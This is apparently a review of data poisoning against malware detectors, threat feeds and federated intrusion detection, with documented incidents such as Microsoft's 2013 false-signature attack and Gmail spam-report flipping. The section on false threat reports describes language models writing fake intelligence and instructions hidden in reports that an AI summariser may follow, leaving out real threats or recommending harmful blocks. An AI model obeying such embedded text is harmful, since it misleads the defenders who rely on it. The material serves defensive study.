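In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) measured how mislabelled training files affect a malware detector. They used automatic tools to disguise tens of thousands of Windows malware files, added some of them to the detector's training data and varied the share that was mislabelled. Before the attack, 26.1% of the disguised test files escaped the detector. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% escaped. The detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so the usual tests would not have revealed the attack.

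With correct labels, the same disguised files made the detector stronger. Adding them generally reduced the share that escaped detection when no more than 10% were mislabeled, but harmed the detector when 20% were. In a second, more varied collection, the detector still benefited at 20%. The effect therefore depends mainly on how many disguised files also evade the engines that supply the labels. Most leading antivirus products resisted these disguises fairly well.

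The 92.8% figure probably overstates the danger for a well-trained detector. The detector in that test was trained on only a few malware families and recognised 28% of the malware in the second collection. In that collection, 72.9% of the disguised files escaped the local detector even without poisoning, which left less room for the attack to increase that share.

Waiting a few weeks before labelling new files can help against this kind of poisoning because it gives engines time to recognise disguised malware, as about 20 did within two weeks in G and Faloutsos's experiment. But the same delay can make label spoofing worse, because false verdicts on harmless programs also became more common over time. Waiting also means the detector learns about new malware later. A team can shorten this lag by using new files immediately, but only if an independent analysis, such as running them in an isolated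 environment, supports their labels.

### False entries and forged traffic

A false entry in a threat feed can do harm without any machine learning, because many firewalls automatically block whatever the feed lists. Many websites can share one internet address, so a false entry may also affect services the attacker did not target. If a team also uses the feed to label its logs, a detector trained on those logs may learn to treat ordinary visits to a legitimate service as attacks.

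An attacker may be able to poison a threat feed without submitting the false entry. If the attacker sends suspicious packets with a forged source address, a sensor that reports every such packet will report the real owner's address. Operators of the Tor anonymity network have faced this kind of attack. A feed can guard against it by listing an address only after a complete two-way connection, because replies to a forged packet go to the address's real owner, not the attacker. This precaution misses some genuine attacks that need no reply, such as floods of traffic.

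Attackers can also use traffic to mislead systems that write detection rules, or signatures, automatically. Severi and Meyer describe two early attacks on systems that derived signatures from computer worm traffic. Perdisci and colleagues added misleading noise so that the system could not produce a useful signature. Newsome and colleagues used "red herrings", features that appeared in the recorded attacks and that the system came to rely on. The attacker could then escape detection by leaving them out of later attacks. A feed operator can test each new signature on harmless traffic to expose false alarms, but only fresh attack samples would reveal a red herring.

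Subscribers can defend themselves with an allow-list, which can prevent a firewall from blocking essential services such as software updates or payment systems. The list should cover specific services rather than whole hosting companies, because attackers rent servers from those companies too.

Source scoring gives more weight to feeds whose earlier entries proved correct. But a source can keep a high score while being wrong only about the entries that matter to an attacker, as with the reputation systems in intrusion detection networks. A subscriber can therefore require confirmation for any entry that would block an important service, even if the source has a good record.

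Confirmation by a second feed adds little evidence if that feed copied the entry from the first. As with antivirus engines, subscribers need to know where each report originated. Waiting for confirmation also takes time, and an entry may be out of date before anyone confirms it. A subscriber could send an alert at once and block the address only after confirmation. Automatic expiry limits how long an undetected mistake can do harm.

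### False threat reports

Much threat intelligence consists of written reports about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 on security texts, then gave it opening sentences to continue as false reports. Professional threat hunters were as likely to accept the false reports as true ones. The researchers also fed the false reports into a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that other security tools can query, and the graph returned wrong answers.

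GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, so attackers can now write plausible reports with little difficulty. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) examined systems that automatically collect threat information from social networks, forums and blogs. They used language models to generate false text that misled the classifiers these systems use to select relevant posts. False posts that pass this first stage can flood analysts with useless warnings or corrupt models that learn from the collected text.

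If a language model reads the reports, an attacker can also hide instructions in them, which the model may follow instead of summarising the text. For example, it might leave out a real threat or recommend blocking a harmless address. Operators can limit the damage by not letting the model change firewall rules and by checking every address or file it extracts against other evidence.

Defenders can check some claims in a threat report more easily than others. They can run a malware sample or examine a suspicious server, regardless of how well the report is written. But a claim about who was behind an attack or what the attackers plan next is often impossible to test, so defenders have to rely on the source's track record and on whether other investigators reached the same conclusion from their own data.

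## How realistic are the attacks studied in the laboratory?

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker controlled between 5% and 40% of the sites. An attacker might have to break into millions of devices to reach that share in a federation of phones, but a single break-in is enough in a federation of ten organisations.

### The sceptical case

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on untargeted poisoning has assumed attackers who are implausible in practice. Earlier studies typically simulated 50 to 100 participants, all active in every round, with 20 to 50% malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to make a quarter of the participants malicious.

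The paper, two of whose four authors worked at Google, puts the realistic share much lower, at no more than 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from observed attacks.

The argument is largely about cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would still have to unlock them, avoid detection and adapt the malicious code whenever the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

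The table shows the accuracy they report for plain averaging.

| Task and number of participants | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Colour photographs, 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records, 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of 9 or 10 points is not negligible, although the paper's results section gives a loss of only about 2 points for altered updates on handwritten characters. The figures for altered updates are also hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of one participant.

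Plain averaging holds up mainly because the server rarely selects an attacker. With 34,000 phones, three of them malicious, and 50 selected per round, an attacker takes part about once in 227 rounds. When one does, a single greatly enlarged update can wreck the model. The paper measures the highest accuracy reached during training, so a run can still score well if the model was accurate before such a round.

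Simple defences made a clearer difference. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, realistic attacks lowered accuracy by no more than about one point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants altering their updates, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping. A vendor with millions of devices could therefore get good protection against untargeted attacks by capping the size of updates, which takes little computation.

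This conclusion does not extend to backdoors. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant one despite state-of-the-art defences.

### A test with spam and malware

Bi and colleagues carried out a similar test on security data. They trained a detector of text-message spam on 52,692 messages and a detector of Android malware on 8,510 apps. They simulated two federations. One had 200 phones, 20 of which took part in each round, and the other had 20 organisations, all of which took part in every round. Malicious participants reversed all their labels, and the server used plain averaging. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

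| Malicious sites | Spam, phones | Spam, organisations | Malware, phones | Malware, organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 6.59 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 20.04 | 3.25 | 1.65 |
| 40% | 98.58 | 50.20 | 8.01 | 3.64 |

The malware detector was much more resilient than the spam detector, but some of the averages cover widely varying results. The loss of 9.68 points, for example, has a reported spread of ±14.53, so the same attack could do almost nothing or a great deal of damage. The loss of 98.58 points equals the clean detector's accuracy, which would mean that the poisoned detector got every message wrong. Label flipping alone hardly explains this result, because a detector that called everything spam would still be right about half the time.

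Bi and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to poison all of a phone's data, because the phone also receives messages from other people. When 40% of phones had a quarter of their data poisoned, accuracy fell by only 0.81 points for spam and 1.21 for malware. These small losses are plausible because only about 10% of all labels were wrong, and they resemble the losses when 10% of phones were fully poisoned.

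Altered updates also did little damage when attackers controlled 1% of the phones (two of 200), the share treated as realistic in the study. Three stealthy attacks, including A Little Is Enough and Min-Max, lowered the spam detector's score by at most 1.52 points and the malware detector's by at most 0.14. With more attackers and uneven data, robust rules were unpredictable. In some tests they reduced a loss of over 45 points to about one, but in others they had no effect or increased the loss.

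The data were easier to classify than real phone data would be. All the malware dated from 2010 to 2012 and all the harmless apps from 2015 or later, so the detector could partly rely on an app's age. About 70% of the harmless "text messages" were posts from Twitter.

### A hidden family barely changes the average

Bi and colleagues left measuring targeted attacks to future work, so their results do not show whether a malicious site could hide one malware family.

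Overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack. The malware came from 133 families, averaging 32 apps each. An average family would have about three apps in the test set of 851, so a detector that missed the whole family would lose only about 0.4 points of accuracy. Some of the attacked detectors scored up to 0.7 points higher than the detector without an attack, so chance alone had a larger effect.

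Khan and colleagues showed a related problem with photographs. They removed 90% of the training images from nine of ten classes and then attacked the classifier. Its overall accuracy was 48%, but its average accuracy across the classes was only 27%, because the one common class raised the overall figure.

### One member out of ten

In a small federation, a single compromised member is already a larger share than the sceptics assume attackers control. One member exceeds the 5% limit that Bi and colleagues set for data poisoning if the federation has fewer than 20 members, and their 1% limit for model poisoning if it has fewer than 100. The next table compares the phone federation above with one of ten equal organisations over 500 rounds.

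| | 34,000 phones, 50 per round | Ten organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised members | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all members | About 0.01% | 10% |
| Rounds in which an attacker takes part | About 2 | 500 |
| One attacker's weight in such a round | 2% | 10% |

In Merzouk's experiments, a 10% share was already enough to get most of the chosen traffic past a detector trained with plain averaging.

Like Bi and colleagues, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning by an organisation unlikely. They cite contracts and professionally maintained systems, and argue that an intruder would have to stay inside those systems for a long time. They say large data breaches, by contrast, are short-lived and can steal information but not change the systems.

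That distinction is doubtful for security federations. Ransomware changes its victims' systems, and *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025), a study of federated ransomware detection, lists finance, health care and manufacturing as frequent targets. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to reach the computer that trains the model or the credentials used to submit updates. The intruder also has a motive that an attacker of a phone keyboard lacks, because a detector that misses attacks could make the other members' networks easier to enter.

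An intruder who can change only labels or logs has fewer options. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated organisations that collect data from many users, a few of whom submit poisoned data. The poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy, even with plain averaging, whether those users were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. But an attacker using an analyst's account that can relabel a whole malware family has more control over that family than a few dishonest customers would have.

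### Identities and inside knowledge

The cost of false identities depends on the size of the federation and on who may join. At $25 per phone, 10% of a million phones would cost about $2.5 million, but 10% of 1,000 phones would cost only $2,500. A share of participants that is unaffordable at Gboard's scale may therefore be cheap in a small pilot project. In a federation of organisations, an attacker would have to get a false company admitted, which is probably harder than compromising an existing member.

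Laboratory attackers often know more than real ones would. Khan and colleagues generally let attackers see every honest update and know the aggregation rule, while the attackers in Bi and colleagues' study knew neither. A member organisation may well know the rule, because members need to agree on how the federation works. It normally won't see other members' updates unless the system distributes them, as RADAR does.

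A lone attacker also lacks the colluders that some stealthy attacks rely on. Under the formula for A Little Is Enough, a single attacker among ten sites would need five of the nine honest sites to have values further out than its false one. Because five is more than half of nine, the formula allows no shift. Experiments in which a fifth of the sites collude therefore overstate the danger of this attack to a small federation with one compromised member. They are less informative about a member that relabels a family nobody else has seen.

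### Flaws in how researchers test defences

The choice of test can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Besides the frequent use of handwritten digits and simple attacks, Khan and colleagues found these practices in their survey of 50 papers on defences:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Giving all sites similar data | About 50% |
| Using a slow training method, in which sites send one training step at a time | About 40% |
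| Testing a federation of many devices | 24% |
| Reporting results for individual sites | 4% |

How effective a defence appears can depend on the data used to test it. In one test of the trimmed mean with 20% of sites malicious, the same attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on handwritten digits and by up to 50% on colour photographs. If only the digits had been tested, the defence would have seemed very effective.

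Other flaws exaggerate the threat. With the slow training method, an attack reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. A faster method reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack reduced that only to 96%. In a language task with more than 300,000 participants, attackers did serious damage to plain averaging when they made up 20% of participants but had no effect when they made up less than 2%.

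Some papers also omit an obvious comparison. Khan and colleagues found that FedRecover, which rebuilds a poisoned model mostly from estimated updates, reached about 76% accuracy in one test, while training a new model from scratch with the same number of real updates from the sites reached about 80%.

### Faulty traffic data

Many intrusion detection experiments use CICIDS2017, which contains traffic recorded over five days on a test network. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), users have reported duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and outdated attack tools. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes a timing flaw that caused the software that turned packets into flows to end some connections incorrectly. Wrong labels are a particular problem in poisoning experiments, because an attacker who poisons 0.001% of the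 data may add fewer errors than the dataset already contains.

Results are hard to compare even when researchers name the same dataset. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers interpret a dataset's classes differently and sometimes leave some out.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) started from a corrected version of CICIDS2017 and still removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows because they were exact duplicates or had the same features as flows with a different label. The cleaned data included only 104 web attack flows and 736 botnet flows. Four detectors trained on it caught at least 99.9% of attacks from known families, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. But Zaro calls these scores a ceiling, because a random split puts nearly identical flows from the same attack into both the training and the test data. The federated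 forest's 99.96% accuracy on CICIDS2017 may be inflated for the same reason.

When Zaro left one attack family at a time out of the training data, the two neural networks caught on average only 26% and 23% of the omitted family's attacks, while the two tree-based detectors caught 76% and 40%. An attacker with a new family may therefore not need to poison the training data. Poisoning is more useful for a family that the joint detector would otherwise learn to catch, and an experiment can measure that benefit only if it also reports how an unpoisoned detector performs.

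### One dataset divided into imaginary organisations

Few public datasets come from separate organisations. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that most were collected centrally and do not reflect how data differ between sites. Researchers therefore create sites by dividing up one collection, and the method varies widely:

- *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security* (2026) divided CICIDS2017 among four sites.
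- *AoI-Guided Client Selection for Robust and Timely Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) divided a reduced version of it among 50 sites in random, uneven proportions and made 20% of them malicious.
- *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2025) grouped its traffic by destination address. With UNSW-NB15, it gave each site only one class of traffic.

Merzouk's 1,000 portions of UNSW-NB15 held about 82 records each, far fewer than a real network produces.

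Dividing data artificially among simulated sites can favour either the attacker or the defender. A malicious update is easier to spot when the sites are too alike, as in the DÏoT simulation, but a defence may mistake honest sites for attackers when each has a single class of traffic. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that the same defence can behave very differently depending on how the data is divided, yet most studies test only one division.

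*Cross-Regional Malware Detection via Model Distilling and Federated Learning*, by Botacin and Gomes, starts from a more natural division of data, because antivirus companies hold different malware data depending on the country in which they operate. Even CELEST, which had logs from two real universities, used simulated sites for its poisoning tests.

### Federated detectors in production

There is little public evidence that commercial security products use federated learning to train detectors. Shejwalkar et al. and Khan et al. give the same three examples of its use in production: Gboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. None of these detects malware or intrusions. Shejwalkar et al. also wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use.

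*Federated Cyber Defense* describes how ransomware detectors could learn on customers' servers, but it is a research study and does not show that any product works this way. CELEST, also a research project, ran on live university traffic. A company might use federated learning without announcing it, so such products may exist despite the lack of public examples.

Pooled malware labels and threat feeds, by contrast, are in everyday use, so poisoning them is probably a greater practical risk today than sending false model updates.

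## Has poisoning been observed outside the laboratory?

Attackers have poisoned shared security data in practice. In the best-documented case, from March 2013, attackers misled Microsoft's antivirus software into flagging harmless printer software, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. None of the cases in this section involved federated learning or showed measurable damage to a machine-learning detector.

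The table orders the cases by how clearly false data changed a security system's decisions, starting with the clearest.

| Case | Who reported it | What the false data corrupted | Reported harm | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | The company itself | Automatically generated signatures | False alarms affecting hundreds of thousands of customers | Unknown |
| Kaspersky Lab, 2012 | The company itself | Its malware database | False alarms on three popular programs | Unknown |
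| Harmless test files, 2010 | Kaspersky Lab, which ran the test | Other vendors' verdicts | None | Not an attack |
| Tor relays, 2024 | The Tor Project | Abuse reports | A few relays briefly offline | Not named |
| AVG and Avast, until 2013 | Company executives | Incoming malware samples | No figures | Unknown |
| Mutated ransomware, 2020 | McAfee researchers | Labels for one malware family | None | Unknown |
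| Gmail, 2017–2018 | A Google researcher | Users' spam reports | None | Spammers, not named |

### Twenty harmless files

In January 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab showed journalists how a false verdict spreads from one vendor to others. According to the company's own account, *On the way to better testing* on Securelist, it made 20 harmless files and added a false detection for ten of them to its product. Over the next few days, it re-uploaded all 20 files to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files.

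Later accounts differ on the details. Reuters mentions only the ten files with false detections, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a news site about computer crime, credits them to a German computer magazine. The magazine had run a separate test the year before, using a single harmless file. Kaspersky Lab added a false detection for that file on request, and some months later more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it.

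The figure of 14 is a maximum, and some of those vendors may not have copied the verdict. The rival company ESET pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files. At least one other vendor called them merely "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky Lab thought overly aggressive detection rules had caused some of the alarms. Results for the ten files without a false detection could have shown how many alarms had this cause, but the company's account doesn't give them.

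ESET also mentioned a report that at least two products later flagged another trivial program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. ESET suspected that a vendor had turned the false verdicts into a general rule about that compiler's output. If so, the ten false labels had affected files that nobody had submitted, much as a poisoned detector generalises from its training data.

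The two companies disagreed about the cause. Kaspersky Lab blamed product tests that treat a file as malicious when several scanners flag it. In such tests, a vendor that correctly leaves a clean file unflagged appears to have missed malware. ESET blamed vendors and testers who do not check their samples. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, an analyst from each company then agreed that such errors can spread between vendors and bias comparative tests.

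A false verdict can also spread without any vendor planting it. Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2015 that more than three years earlier, his company had tested this by sending a testing laboratory two slightly modified harmless files and explaining that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and half of the products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web never did. Sharov was recalling these numbers years later, so they are less reliable than Kaspersky Lab's.

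### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

Kaspersky Lab soon became a victim of the weakness it had demonstrated. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky writes that for several months in 2012 the company received slightly modified copies of the Steam and Mail.ru game clients and the QQ messenger, through channels such as VirusTotal. Somebody had added malicious code to these legitimate programs in the places where automatic systems would look for it.

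Kaspersky Lab's system classified several dozen of these files as malicious and stored them in its database. The false alarms began in November 2012, when the real developers released new versions of their programs. The company's products flagged the new versions because they resembled the stored files.

*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that Microsoft issued wrong detections for a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility on 7 March 2013. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Its investigation found that hundreds of specially made files had entered its automated systems the day before the detections.

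In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the same two Microsoft employees explain how the attack worked:

1. The attacker added fragments of known detection patterns to harmless files and submitted them to VirusTotal.
2. Many vendors flagged the files and passed them on to other companies.
3. Microsoft's automated analysis took the files for disguised malware.
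4. It generated a signature from a part of the file that contained ordinary, harmless code.
5. The original programs contained the same code, so the signature matched them on customers' computers.

Label spoofing, which Lan and colleagues later measured with Android apps, relies on the same principle. The attacker only needed to be able to submit files anonymously, without access to Microsoft or membership of any sharing scheme. This is the weakest attacker position described at the start, yet it led to the most widespread harm in the table.

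Microsoft counted about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. From the end of April until at least October, it received about 2,000 more. Reuters describes them all as altered good files, but Batchelder and Jia say the later ones were junk files used to probe the signatures. One of these nearly caused another false alarm, because a signature for it also matched a harmless program.

Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker was still learning the system's weaknesses and might later use them against a chosen victim. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

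Other companies described similar attacks to Reuters. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, a former chief technology officer of AVG, recalled that waves of doctored samples arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, ending at the beginning of 2013. Avast employees found a large range of doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. Neither company said how many customers were affected. Security executives told Reuters that the damage is hard to estimate because antivirus software raises false alarms for many reasons, and companies often correct them after only a few customers notice.

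### An accusation without proof

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab accused the company of causing such false alarms at rival firms for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller competitors for copying the company's work. Both asked to remain anonymous and declined to describe any particular attack in detail.

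Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim itself. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer case, and Batchelder declined to comment on whether the company was involved.

Two weeks later, Reuters reported that it had seen emails, including one dated 23 July 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky wrote of a growing desire to hit AVG with false positives. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine. Even if this email is genuine, it expresses a wish in 2009 and doesn't show who made the files that reached Microsoft four years later.

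Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a closed meeting in Berlin in October 2013. According to Kaspersky, some participants suspected another vendor, while others suspected a powerful attacker trying to adapt malware to avoid detection. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who were tricking the industry for their own amusement. Batchelder told Microsoft's staff not to look for the culprit, because the priority was to repair systems that relied too much on trust. No one has publicly established who was responsible.

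### What the vendors changed

Microsoft began automatically detecting doctored harmless files and restricted the kinds of signatures its systems could create from them. It also required files to match a cryptographic fingerprint where it had previously relied on a weaker checksum. For exchanges between companies, Batchelder and Jia list a requirement that whoever shares a sample confirm where it came from.

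That last measure addresses a problem that better signatures cannot solve. Two of the doctored files were in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Vendors had passed them to services that pool samples, which then passed them to the laboratory. A vendor that correctly ignored the files risked a worse test result, the same pressure that Kaspersky Lab had described in 2010.

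The waves of doctored samples stopped after AVG built special filters for them and improved its detection engine. Kaspersky Lab also changed its algorithms. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false alarms had become a much smaller problem, partly because companies no longer accepted a competitor's verdict so readily.

In the same year, VirusTotal (2015) began a project called "trusted source", in which large software makers share their catalogues of files. If an engine flags one of these files, VirusTotal alerts the engine's vendor. It also marks the file as trusted when passing it on, so that other vendors do not copy the error. Grooten (2015) reports in *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* that the project found more than 6,000 false positives in its first week, using only Microsoft's files.

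These were not necessarily the result of attacks. VirusTotal attributes many false positives to signatures and rules that vendors deliberately make broad to catch new malware. But among so many ordinary mistakes, a vendor could easily overlook a few that an attacker had provoked. A catalogue of trusted files also does not protect against the opposite error, in which a detector accepts malware.

### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

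MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had appeared on VirusTotal within a short time. They all had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that somebody had used an automatic tool to turn an original file into many mutated versions.

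Several vendors labelled the mutants as members of the ransomware family, although most of them could not run. The entry then states that the mutants poisoned the training data for machine-learning models that recognise the family. But it names no model, gives no detection rates from before or after, and cites no references. The original text of the case, in *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020), names McAfee's Christiaan Beek as the reporter but contains no measurements either. The evidence for the labels is therefore reasonably good, but the effect on a model is an assumption.

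It is unclear whether the effect would have been harmful. The mutants derived from the ransomware, so the family label was partly right. Košťál and Jureček found that disguised malware generally made a detector stronger when most of it had correct labels, and the mutants might similarly have helped detectors recognise altered copies. They might also have led detectors to associate the tool's traces with ransomware, which could cause false alarms on other files the tool had processed.

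The motive is also unknown, and the ATLAS entry lists the actor as unknown. The uploader may only have wanted to find out whether the mutants would escape detection. Intent determines whether a case counts as poisoning or as a test of evasion.

### Spam reports from spammers

The Gmail case is the only one in the table where the target was certainly a machine-learning classifier. Gmail users can report messages as spam or not spam, and these reports help train its filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

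This is label flipping on a shared detector. Each account contributes a few labels, the spammers control many accounts, and everyone who uses Gmail depends on the filter. Bursztein does not state whether any of the four attempts changed the filter, so the case shows that attackers try to poison a deployed classifier but not that they succeed. Even a successful attempt might have let little spam through, because Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system and other checks.

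Bursztein recommends three defences, which resemble those for federated learning:

- **Limit each contributor's share.** No small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. The developer can cap the number of examples per user or give further examples less weight.
- **Compare the new classifier with the old one.** Both can process the same traffic before the new one goes into use, and large differences call for an investigation.
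- **Require a minimum result on a fixed test set.** The set should contain representative attacks and normal messages, and a classifier that fails on them should not go into use.

The first defence is only as strong as the control over identities. Bursztein describes busy black markets for accounts and internet addresses, which exist largely because many services limit what each user can do. The fixed test set has the same blind spots as any other trusted dataset.

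### Forged scans from Tor relays

Attackers also use reports to get innocent parties punished, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In October 2024, for example, hosting companies began receiving complaints that servers of the Tor anonymity network were scanning other computers for open ports. *Defending the Tor network* (2024), by a member of the Tor Project, explains that the servers had sent no such traffic and that an attacker had sent connection requests with the servers' addresses forged as the source.

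Automatic systems elsewhere recorded the requests and sent complaints to the hosting companies, including OVH and Hetzner. Some suspended servers or blocked addresses. A few relays (the volunteers' servers that carry Tor traffic) went offline for a time, but users noticed no effect. The Tor Project believes the attacker wanted to get the addresses onto blocklists.

Investigators traced the forged packets to their source with help from the security company GreyNoise and others, and the source went offline on 7 November. The Tor Project did not name a culprit. Three days later, a relay operator wrote on a Tor Project (2024) mailing list that forged packets were still arriving and triggering complaints. The reply offered several possible explanations, including that the attacker had moved, somebody else had copied the idea, or the operator had misread the traffic.

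This case involved no learned model. It matters for shared detectors because the complaints looked like independent evidence, but one attacker had caused them and, according to gus, much of the reporting came from a single organisation. A team that used such reports to label its logs would have trained its detector to classify Tor relays as scanning other networks.

### Why the lack of federated cases is weak evidence

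The public record is a poor guide to how often poisoning happens. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a copy of the ATLAS entry on that technique, lists one research exercise and two incidents: the mutated ransomware and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write abusive messages in 2016. It omits the 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus software and the attempts on Gmail. Since the list leaves out the best documented incident in the field, the absence of a federated detector from it is only weak evidence that none has been poisoned.

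Federated detectors have also had few opportunities to appear there, because hardly any are publicly known to be in commercial use. Suppose attackers have poisoned ten of 20 federated detectors in operation, and each poisoning has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. The chance that no case has become public is then $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With 100 poisonings among 200 detectors, it would be less than one in 30,000. If such detectors spread, a lack of reported cases will therefore become stronger evidence against widespread poisoning, provided that operators look for poisoning and report it.

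Companies have been slow to report poisoning. The waves of doctored samples at AVG began around 2009, but Ben-Itzhak described them to Reuters only in 2015, after leaving the company. Microsoft published its account within months, but it could hardly have hidden an error that prompted complaint calls from many customers. A federation that found a corrupt member might prefer to settle the matter privately, since publicity could embarrass the member and drive others away.

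Whether poisoning is noticed depends even more on the kind of error it causes. Most of the documented successes made a system flag or punish something harmless, and the victims of such errors complain. When a detector accepts malware, there is no alarm and often no complaint. The Gmail attempts, the case whose outcome remains unknown, aimed at this less visible error. A backdoor for one malware family would be even harder to notice.

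Even an operator who noticed the missed malware would have trouble proving that somebody had poisoned the model. Detectors miss new malware families even when nobody has attacked them, and honest sites sometimes mislabel files. The operator would need a sample of the malware, the updates each site had sent, and a test showing that one site's updates had caused the error. If the federation kept no old updates, or used secure aggregation, the operator might never be able to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.
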